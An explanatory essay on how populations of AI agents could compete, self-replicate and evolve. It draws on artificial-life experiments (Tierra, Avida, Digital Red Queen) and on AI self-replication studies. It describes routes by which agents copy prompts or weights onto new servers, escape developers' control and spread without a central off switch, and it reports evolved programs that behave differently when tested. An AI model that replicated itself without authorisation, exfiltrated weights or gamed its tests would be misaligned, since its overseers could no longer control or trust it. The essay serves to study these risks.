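# Ecosystems of competing, self-replicating and evolving AI systems, and how they could be governed

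## What an ecosystem of AI systems would be

An ecosystem of AI systems is a large and varied population of AI systems that act on their own, interact, and draw on the same limited computing power, money and network access. In stronger versions of the idea, the systems also copy themselves, the copies differ, and the ones that last or spread best become the most common. The idea borrows from ecology and evolutionary biology, and is an alternative to an older account of where advanced AI leads.

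The older idea is the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In this account, a machine that is good enough at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs an even better one. Modern versions usually describe this happening to one system or family of systems inside one company's data centre, so the questions they raise are about that system, such as what goals it has and who can switch it off.

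In his newsletter *The Real AI*, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the AI-risk non-profit Evitable, describes a scenario in which AI developers race as fast as they can. They hand decisions to their AI systems because waiting for a person takes time, and they do so before they know how to check those systems properly. The systems do the research, choose which machines to build, manage investments, run companies and decide which other AI systems to deal with. Krueger compares this last task to deciding whether to trust a website or a new employee, which people do by rules of thumb, with many errors, and often knowing that the other party is a bit unreliable but hard to do without.

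On this view, the fastest way to race is to keep building new systems for particular jobs, process data locally and share it selectively. After enough rounds, many very different machines, some software and some physical, control more and more of the world's resources, and no one can steer them from a central point. Testing each machine separately might miss most of what matters, because the important effects would come from interactions between machines, as they do in an economy. Krueger thinks this outcome is more likely than the single-system explosion and much harder to navigate.

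This argument is a chain of conjectures, some weaker than others. Krueger himself notes that many professional athletes keep their hair long, so even fierce competition leaves some inefficiency. The step from speed to variety looks weaker. He expects specialisation because one big model for every purpose seems inefficient. Au reads the trend the opposite way in *Claude Mythos and the future of AI agents*, because Anthropic's Mythos model became very good at finding security holes through general training, with little special-purpose machinery around it. A few powerful models may therefore make many specialised products unnecessary. If Au is right, there could still be a huge number of AI systems at work, but they would be far more alike than Krueger supposes. Neither has data that would settle the question.

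The forum essay *The Next Ecology*, written after July 2026, describes a similar ecosystem that arises through escape. A model gets a copy of itself onto a server it controls, then experiments on its own copies to see which do best. The essay's author suspects this will begin by the end of 2027, a guess based partly on the output of an online forecasting tool. In Krueger's version, people give control away, so no system needs to escape. Better security would help prevent escapes but would do very little to stop people from giving control away.

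### Agents, weights, system prompts and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its abilities are stored in its weights, often many billions of numbers that the developer adjusts through training. The weights are kept in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep them on their own servers and charge for each request.

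A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before any task, covering what its job is, what it may do and what tone to take. Editing the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The harness (Au uses the common term "scaffolding") is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop.

Together, these parts make an AI agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. Companies use the word loosely. The technology news site The Decoder complains, in *Frontier Radar #1*, that Microsoft spent months selling glorified prompt templates as "agents". The site's own test is whether the system works out its own steps. Given an image to analyse, OpenAI's o3 model searched the web, wrote code to zoom in on the picture, searched again and then answered, though no person had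 laid out that sequence. Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, adds that an agent checks the actual result of each action before taking the next, and that developers commonly build in a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds.

It matters which of these parts a copy contains. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer but, as Axios' *The bot population bomb* explains, carries out tasks by calling bigger models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. A copy of an OpenClaw agent that relies on Claude contains only a harness and some text. The weights stay with Anthropic, which can refuse to serve the copy. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't depend on a model provider in this way.

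### When a population evolves

A population can grow and become more varied without evolving. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, none of which refers to genes or life. Members of the population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differential reproduction).

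A made-up case shows how they work together. Take 1,000 agents that do small online jobs and pay for their own server time. Ten of them have a line in their system prompt that makes them thriftier with computing. Each week new copies replace the old agents. An ordinary agent leaves one copy on average and a thrifty agent leaves 1.2, because it has money to spare, and every copy carries its parent's prompt. Biologists call the expected number of copies a variant's fitness, so the fitnesses here are 1 and 1.2. The ratio of thrifty to ordinary agents starts at 10 to 990, or 1/99, and grows by a factor of 1.2 each week:

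ratio after *t* weeks = 1.2^*t* / 99

The two kinds are about equal in number at week 25. After a year, thrifty agents outnumber ordinary ones by roughly 130 to 1. Nobody chose thrift, and the shift doesn't require any agent to want to spread.

The effect disappears if any one condition is missing. If all 1,000 prompts are identical, there are no differences to select among. If each new copy draws its prompt at random from the original stock, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting the thrifty line whatever prompt its parent had, so the thrifty share stays near 1 per cent however many copies the thrifty agents make. If thrift brings no extra copies, the share changes only by chance.

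Heredity is the easy condition for software to meet. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers AI devices that parents pass to their children along with their genes, and points out that passing on the devices only requires transferring algorithms from one machine to another.

Differential reproduction has caused more argument. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* accepts that any replicating system with heritable differences in the ability to replicate will evolve. It describes a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. It replies that this cannot happen until computers replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That may be the right condition for displacing people,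 but it is too strict a condition for evolving at all, because Lewontin's scheme does not specify who does the copying. Wheat, for example, has evolved for thousands of years even though farmers sow it.

Some theorists would loosen the condition further and not require reproduction. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* support the claim that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce, provided that some kinds last longer than others because of how they interact with their surroundings. This claim depends heavily on the paper's definition of evolution, which includes any change in the mix of variants that comes about in this way. The same reasoning applies easily to AI agents. If users neglect to switch off one kind of agent but do switch off its rivals, that kind becomes a larger share of the population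 without copying itself.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Most of the debate about AI evolution concerns the difference between evolution that humans direct, as with wheat, and evolution that they don't, as with weeds. In an April 2026 paper warning of what they call evolvable AI, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels named these the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. According to the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction in a breeder scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open environments and human control erodes.

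The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the three overstate how close the danger is, but he accepts the division. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he likens it to a distinction he and a colleague had already drawn between domestication and blind evolution, and says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. A breeder can even select directly for good behaviour. For example, programmers could breed systems for predictability, according to The NESS (2026), a blog on science and scepticism.

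A company that tries a thousand variants of a system prompt, keeps the ten best and deletes the others is a breeder. Agents that earn money, rent servers and start further copies without anyone's permission would form an ecosystem. But the definitions combine who sets the standard of success with who can stop the copying, and people can control one without the other. Suppose thousands of people download an open-weight model, modify it and post their versions for others to download. Each person chooses deliberately, but no one can recall the copies, so this case fits neither definition.

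Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but expect it to remain hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Under the current definitions, two reasonable people could disagree about which scenario applies to the same population of downloaded models. The paper proposes that assessors examine the whole system around a model for the ingredients of evolution, as well as what the model can do.

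### The Cambrian comparison

Writers who expect an AI ecosystem, including Krueger, often compare it to the Cambrian explosion. The science-fiction writer David Brin makes a pun of the comparison in the title of *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026).

The original Cambrian explosion was the abrupt appearance of bilaterians in the fossil record around 538.8 million years ago. Bilaterians are animals with a left and a right side, including insects, snails and people. *Exploring the Causes of the Cambrian Explosion* places the whole episode between 560 and 520 million years ago, so it was sudden only by geological standards.

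Biologists still argue about the cause of the Cambrian explosion. One proposal, described in *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution*, is that eroded rock added large amounts of calcium and phosphate to the sea, algae bloomed and released oxygen, and animals then had both the energy for active lives and the material for shells. According to *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation*, more oxygen may have let existing groups expand, but it does not explain the origin of new groups or of features such as skeletons and segmented bodies. *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?* argues that no environmental change could have produced complex bodies until the genes for building them were in place. But many of those genes are much older than the explosion, according to *At the Origin of Animals*, so they cannot have triggered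 it by themselves. *The Cosmic Zoo* reports that most authors think the explosion required both preconditions and a trigger.

Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, used 203 genes and 2,232 bodily characters to estimate how fast animals evolved along the branches of their family tree. Both genes and bodily characters changed fastest between the middle of the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, and the very start of the Cambrian. Changes in characters related to development and reproduction sped up first. Even at the peak, rates were only about ten times the background level, and they stayed high over tens of millions of years. Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution, and that a later burst of ecological variety built on novelties that already existed.

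That revised version suits AI agents better than the popular one. Language models were in wide use for some years before the agent boom of early 2026, which came when developers put them into harnesses that opened up new kinds of work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) draws this parallel, comparing the models' reasoning power to a richer energy supply and agent designs to new body plans. The parallel describes rapid diversification into new niches fairly well, but it predicts very little. The same paper calls a related parallel, between the energy use of animals and the computing use of agents, "suggestive rather than predictive".

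The comparison fails in other respects. The time scales differ by a factor of millions. The early animals also had no designers, whereas people write the harnesses, train the models and decide which products to keep, so most of today's variety in AI systems is more like the result of breeding than of natural selection.

The third difference is how new traits spread. Software can take finished parts from any other software, whereas an animal inherits its body plan from its parents and cannot acquire a working eye from an unrelated species. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria, which acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, and reports the suggestion that a language model could predict what functions it needs to survive and then find code that supplies them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like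 organisms may soon emerge* adds that an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. These abilities would make AI evolution faster than animal evolution. AI systems might also be less diverse, because a useful part can appear in every lineage at once and thousands of differently named agents may be calling the same three or four models.

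### Many products, many interactions, or an evolving population

The phrase "Cambrian explosion of agents" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

The plainest claim is that there are many new agent products. Axios uses the Cambrian image this way to describe the wave of tools that developers released in early 2026, and quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan's guess that any serious use of agents will bring their number to a trillion "very quickly". A trillion agents that people start, use and shut down would be a large industry. In the same article, Axios also predicts that agents will "begin copying and improving themselves".

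Another claim is that agents increasingly interact with one another. Examples are Moltbook, a discussion forum that admits only bots, and Gas Town, a project in which dozens of coding agents monitor each other's work. Giansiracusa argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together. In *AI Superorganisms*, a scenario from April 2025, AI-run corporations turn into autonomous collectives that clash with one another before overtaking humanity in early 2027. Interacting agents can produce unexpected behaviour that no single agent would. Researchers built *TerraLingua* (2026), a shared world of language-model agents with no preset goals, to study how new behaviour develops. But agents can surprise their makers, form habits and learn from each other without any change in the population of variants.

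Showing that an evolving population exists requires evidence that variants differ, that copies inherit the differences, and that some variants have spread because of them. A family tree with the number of copies on each branch could provide this evidence, but a count of products or a log of messages could not. Brin writes as if the matter were settled, saying that AI entities are already escaping from the big laboratories and reproducing in the wild. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who are among the scientists most worried about evolvable AI, claim less. In *Reply to Boudry*, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, and say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario.

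## What evolved in earlier populations of competing programs

Since about 1990, researchers in the field of artificial life have run populations of self-copying programs inside simulated computers. These programs are far simpler than any AI agent, but researchers can read every one, trace its ancestors and count its copies, which provides a kind of evidence that is missing for AI systems.

### Tierra

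The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known early system, at the University of Delaware. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) says he wanted to create a digital parallel to the Cambrian explosion. He skipped the origin of life by writing the first organism himself, then watched whether variety followed. Tierra was a virtual computer, meaning software that imitates a computer, and Ray chose this partly for safety. Programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Programs inside a virtual computer were no more dangerous than a text file.

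The programs lived in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions. They took short turns on the processor. Ray compared memory to living space and processor time to energy.

Ray's first program, the "ancestor", was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, and reserved a free block of memory of that length. A copying routine then copied the instructions into the block one at a time. The program then split off the copy, which received its own turns on the processor, and started making another. The first copy took 839 steps and each later one took 813.

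The markers turned out to be important. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives an exact address. In Tierra, it gives a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the system searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray took the idea from the way protein molecules find each other by shape. In the ancestor, 48 of the 80 instructions only form such patterns.

Variation came from random errors. The system flipped about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions it executed, and about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied. A few instructions also gave wrong results, for example by adding two instead of one.

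The soup filled up with about 375 programs after about 400,000 executed instructions. Once memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs from the head of a queue. New programs joined at the back, so the oldest were usually deleted first. A program that caused an error moved one place nearer the head, so faulty programs tended to be deleted sooner, and Ray set no other standard of success.

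### Parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and a single flipped bit could produce one. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the marker in front of the copying routine. If the last bit of that instruction flips, the marker becomes identical to the one at the program's end, and the program measures its own length as 45. Its offspring then contain only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.

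Such a program cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra only prevented programs from overwriting one another, so any program could read or run a neighbour's code. When the short program searched for the copying routine it lacked, the search continued into the surrounding memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If an intact program lay within that range, its routine copied the short program.

The parasite did not harm its host directly, but it competed well for space because it had only 45 instructions to copy. It could not eliminate the hosts, because when they became scarce, the parasites' searches failed. These errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, much as predators and prey do in standard ecological models.

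Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Parasites of 51 instructions sometimes overcame this resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it.

The hyper-parasites were 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, and one that Ray analysed differed from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved in this population. They could reproduce only next to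 others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. Later, cheats of 27 instructions appeared between these neighbours and intercepted control as it passed.

Ray had designed none of this into the ancestor. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger. But his design of the world made parasites possible, because any program could run another's code and a search for a missing part could continue past a program's own boundary.

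Ray could also reverse whether programs evolved to be shorter or longer by changing one number in the rule for sharing out processor time. The number of instructions a program could execute per turn was proportional to its length raised to a power that he chose. A power below 1 gave short programs more processor time for each instruction they had to copy, a power above 1 gave long programs more, and a power of 1 favoured neither. According to Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In one run that favoured length, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

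Longer programs were more likely to be copied with errors, because they had more places where an error could occur. Ray reports that two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the mutation rate stayed the same. He suspected that hardly any program of that length could copy itself accurately.

He also ran 20 size classes of host together without parasites, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 size classes survived, including the parasite's. This was a single pair of runs, and a properly replicated test of what parasites do to a population would need a different system.

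### Avida: processor time as pay

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Adami, a physicist, calls Tierra "a proof of concept" in the profile *Digital Evolution*. He wanted a system he could experiment on the way microbiologists experiment on bacteria, with many populations under controlled conditions. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* points out that Avida meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution. Its programs compete for memory and processor time, as Tierra's did.

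Avida added rewards for performing tasks chosen by the experimenter. A program that performs one gets extra processor time, which, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, raises its rate of replication. The tasks are usually logic functions on strings of ones and zeros. The language supplies only one such function, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build every other function from NANDs, so the smallest number of NANDs a function needs is an objective measure of its difficulty. The hardest function in the standard set, EQU, checks whether two inputs match and needs five NANDs.

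If an experimenter ties a separate resource to each task, programs that live off different tasks can coexist. Adding parasites leads to webs linking parasites to the hosts they feed on. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* analyses 100 host-parasite webs that evolved in Avida under a broad range of conditions. On average they contained about 20 kinds of host, 20 kinds of parasite and 89 links between them, but the smallest had just one kind of host.

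*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports the clearest result about parasites. The researchers started every population from a program that could perform only the simplest function, and they rewarded hard and easy functions equally. They added parasites to half the populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. The hard function EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

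Parasites drove hosts to become more complex because they kept their old functions as they gained new ones. A host could escape by switching to a function that the parasites lacked. If the parasites had lost their old functions when they followed, the host could have switched back, and the cycle could have repeated indefinitely. Instead, many parasites came to perform four or five functions, so a host could escape only by performing one that no program had used yet, which was usually harder. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only a single mutant at each step, which removed most of the advantage of a broad range. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

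Populations can also evolve EQU without parasites if experimenters reward it directly. In an earlier experiment that Zaman and colleagues describe, 23 of 50 populations did so when the experimenters also rewarded the eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. The most complex functions evolved only when simpler ones were also rewarded. In both experiments, populations evolved a difficult ability by first evolving easier ones that were useful at the time.

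### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

Core War, a game from 1984, is older than either system. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for opponents before attacking.

Ray thought Core War programs were unlikely ever to evolve. Their language has only about ten operations, but he estimated that it has around 10^11 possible instructions once the numbers attached to each operation are counted. A random change to such a program almost always breaks it. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which random changes were more likely to produce a working program.

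Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, kept Core War's language but replaced the random changes with edits by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the model a short manual and an existing warrior, and asked it to modify the code in ways that might improve performance. A simulator scored the result, and the software kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The score rewarded both surviving and destroying other warriors. In a battle with *N* warriors over *T* time steps, the warriors still running share *N*/*T* points equally at each step. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and its opponent with 1.5.

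The model initially wrote weak warriors for this game. A single attempt beat 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors on average. When the model made eight attempts, 22.1 per cent of the human-written warriors lost to at least one of them. The team then ran 1,000 rounds of modification and selection against each of 294 human warriors separately. The resulting specialists together beat 89.1 per cent of the human warriors, and beat or tied 96.3 per cent.

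The last figure is for a whole collection of programs, which the process had tailored to particular opponents. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human-written ones. To get more robust programs, Kumar and colleagues ran a longer contest in which each new warrior had to fight all the previous champions at once. Over successive rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one of the strongest beat about 80 per cent of them. Biologists use "Red Queen", the term in the paper's title, for this kind of contest, in which a species must keep adapting just to hold its place.

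The longer contest also made the champions of 96 separate runs, each with a different starting warrior, behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and visible only in statistics across many runs. Still, it counts against Krueger's expectation that hard competition will produce many very different machines. Every warrior here faced the same arena and scoring rule. Avida's populations stay varied when programs have several ways to survive, so the number of niches may matter more for variety than the intensity of competition.

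*Digital Red Queen* describes a breeder scenario throughout. The researchers chose how to score the warriors, their software selected which ones to keep, and earlier champions never changed in response to later ones.

### Copying that nobody wrote

Ray wrote the ancestor program by hand, and in *Digital Red Queen* the researchers' software bred new programs. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues supplied neither a first replicator nor a copying mechanism in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). They built on a 2024 study by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, in which self-copying programs arose from random code without being given a goal.

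The new experiment began with 524,288 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes in the machine language of the Z80, a microprocessor that the researchers emulated in software. When two programs met, the system joined them into one 64-byte program, ran it from the start, and split the result in half. If the code wrote the first program's bytes over the second's, both halves were now copies of the first. Each round, the system also changed a random byte in one out of every 64 programs. It also tested whether programs could compute a simple polynomial, and those that passed were more likely to meet another program. Passing did not copy them, so programs that could copy themselves soon overwrote those that could only solve the problem.

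Copying arose reliably. The first successful copiers were long chains of instructions that moved two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell because they had no room for anything else. Later, more compact copiers took over, using a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes, which left the rest of the program free for arithmetic. They also survived random changes better, and they took over even when the researchers removed the advantage for solving problems, though more slowly. When the researchers deleted the block-copying instruction from the language, the populations evolved another compact method, a loop that copied one byte at a time.

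One result is about testing. The researchers made slow solutions costly, so that a program that passed had a probability of meeting a partner equal to

1 − *C* × (steps used / 512)

where *C* sets the severity of the penalty. As *C* rose, programs began to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs they went further. During a test, one of the processor's storage slots held the number that the program had to work on, which was zero only one time in sixteen. During a real meeting the slot always held zero. Some programs came to check this slot and to halt early if it held anything else, so they cut their work short in tests and ran on to copy themselves in meetings.

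Programs of only 32 bytes evolved to behave differently when tested, without any awareness of being tested. This required only a detectable difference between the test and the real environment, and a penalty that applied only in the test. The behaviour remained uncommon, but harsher penalties made it more likely.

Contact between groups helped too. Cicala and colleagues divided the population into 32 groups, each with a different polynomial. When programs met partners from the whole population in 5 per cent of meetings, solutions to easy problems spread and became the starting point for harder ones. Groups with no outside contact solved only the simplest class of polynomial. Programs also solved more of the hard problems when the researchers built the copying into the system, because they no longer had to evolve their own means of reproduction and could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic.

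### What carries over to AI agents

Parasitism seems the most likely of these results to recur among AI agents. It requires only limited resources and a way to use another program's machinery, which agents do all the time. An agent that rents its model is in roughly the position of Tierra's 45-instruction parasite, easy to copy but unable to function without its host, except that the model's provider can close the account. The evidence that parasites arise unprompted is narrower than the amount of research on them suggests. They did so in Tierra, but in Avida the experimenters introduce them, and free-living programs cannot evolve into pathogens, according to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*. Avida therefore provides good evidence of how parasites affect a population, but little evidence of how easily they appear.

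These were also closed worlds. Ray could change the rule for allocating processor time, and the change applied to every program at once. No program could leave, and none had to pay for a server or get past a security team. Agents on the internet face more obstacles than Tierra's programs did, and anyone who wants to steer them has much less control than Ray had.

The programs were also tiny, which affects what selection acts on. Most of what a Tierran program did was copy itself, so selection strongly favored shorter programs. Copying an AI agent's prompt takes almost no computation compared with running the model, so there is little reason to expect agents to shrink in the same way. Copying errors probably matter less too. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* cites an Avida result in which, at high mutation rates, slow programs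 that tolerated errors beat faster, more fragile ones. Ordinary file copying is nearly perfect, so AI systems would not face that pressure, and they could be enormous without suffering the fate of Ray's two communities.

The older experiments are most out of date in their reliance on blind mutation. A language model can change a program based on some prediction of the effect, and *Digital Red Queen* shows that this works even in a language Ray had dismissed. Selection still mattered a great deal, since warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt rarely beat human-written ones. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A current one might write better warriors on the first attempt, although Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in preliminary tests. Experiments in which the language models themselves form the population are closer to the case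 of AI agents than any of these experiments.

The last difference is how long new forms keep appearing. Digital populations tend to diversify quickly and then stall. In 1997 Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues compared evolutionary activity in artificial systems and in nature, and concluded that systems like Tierra lack the continuing innovation of natural evolution. They had tested a simpler relative of Tierra without parasites, which weakens the conclusion, but Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's own programs and also found no growth. Cicala and colleagues report a ceiling too, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit and to programs having no way to solve a problem together.

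AI agents may not stall in the same way. Tierra's environment was fixed except for the other programs in it, whereas people keep giving agents new tools, models and kinds of paid work. A population of agents could keep finding new niches as long as people kept creating them, even if, left to itself, it would eventually stop producing anything new.

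## How AI systems copy themselves, and how fast

Ray's ancestor program needed only 80 instructions and some free memory to copy itself. A working copy of an AI agent needs a model, a harness, some instructions, a machine to run on and a way to pay for that machine. Agents are copied in three ways, which differ mainly in who supplies the model and the machine.

### Three routes to another copy

Almost every copy of an AI system today exists because a person or a company wanted it. A provider that gains customers loads the same weights onto more chips, and a user who likes an agent installs it on a laptop. The system needs no skill at copying itself, but it spreads this way only while people find it useful enough to pay for.

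A prompt-based replicator copies its own instructions, memory and harness to another machine and keeps calling a model that someone else runs. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* puts the text files that define an OpenClaw agent at around 50 kilobytes. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, about a million times as much. At 100 megabits per second, sending the model takes over an hour, while sending the text files takes a few thousandths of a second.

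Such an agent copies easily, but every copy needs a small server, an account with a model provider and money to pay for each request. Only a few companies offer models good enough for this kind of work, so if they closed the agents' accounts, most of the agents would stop working. Closing accounts becomes less effective as open-weight models improve, because the agents can switch to them.

A weight-based replicator copies the model itself, so no provider can cut it off, but it has to move a very large file and find hardware with enough memory to run it. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's servers, and some developers have begun to guard against that, according to *Personality self-replicators*. An open-weight model skips this step. For both, copying fails if the hardware is too small or someone is monitoring it.

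A real replicator might combine these routes. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026), imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for computing credits. The scamming model could work without holding any weights.

### Early tests of the separate skills

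In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed that AI systems had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. In their tests of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters made a running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion did so in 90 per cent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, finds statistical gaps in it and notes that both models were weaker than the best of the time. The copies only had to run on a separate file system, so neither model had to find a new machine, pay for it or stay on it. In a follow-up in March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

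Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the parts of replication that the Fudan studies left out. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, replicating onto new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and used them to test five leading models of early 2025.

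The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts meets it. It suits a replicator that can retry freely much better than one that a single failed attempt would expose. The models could rent cloud servers and take model weights from places with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run on new customers, and setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, but that models could soon gain the missing abilities.

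Making a copy and keeping it running are separate problems. The *SOCK* benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) rates a model's ability to replicate and its ability to persist on separate scales. Almost all the headline numbers since then measure replication.

### The whole cycle in one run

In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research reported an experiment that combined the steps of self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent received one written instruction to put a working copy of a model and its harness on a named target server, and no person helped after that. The last milestone was a copy that answered requests. The researchers had planted flaws in the targets, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

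Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of replication attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than a year later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The agents were instructed to replicate, so these figures measure ability, not whether a model would do this unasked.

Claude's 81 per cent success rate also doesn't carry over to later generations of copies. Claude has no access to its own weights. According to the TokenFeed newsletter summary *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast*, the closed models in the study instead installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is weaker than Claude, and the next copy in the chain would depend on Qwen's abilities. In Lewontin's terms, there is no heredity when Claude installs Qwen, and it can begin only when Qwen copies itself.

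The open-weight models in the study did copy themselves. An agent running on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. TokenFeed reports that each hop took about 50 minutes. Euronews repeats the claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. The Fudan group had made much the same claim over a year earlier, but its models never had to reach another computer.

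Part of the jump from 6 to 81 per cent may arise because an agent must succeed at every step to replicate, so its chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose that replication takes five steps and that the agent has the same, independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 57 per cent, the agent completes all five about 6 per cent of the time (0.57^5), and if it is 96 per cent, about 82 per cent of the time. A model can therefore do every step fairly well and still almost never finish, and steady improvement in the separate skills can look like a sudden gain in the ability to replicate.

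A Toronto-led team went further in mid-2026 with a prototype that also used the computing power of the machines it reached. It ran open-weight models on those machines, so each new machine cost the attacker nothing, and no AI company could refuse it service. The team tested it on a network of several kinds of computers and household devices. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes the team's conclusion that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread".

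The team also found that a population of copies can be more reliable than any single copy, because when one fails, others retry. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 per cent. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so the true gain would be smaller.

The test network was isolated, and the team withheld some operational details to prevent misuse, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report.

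### Copies on cheap devices

These experiments used computers powerful enough to run a fairly capable model. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", a study of whether replication could work on much weaker hardware (title as given in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*). William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, wrote the study.

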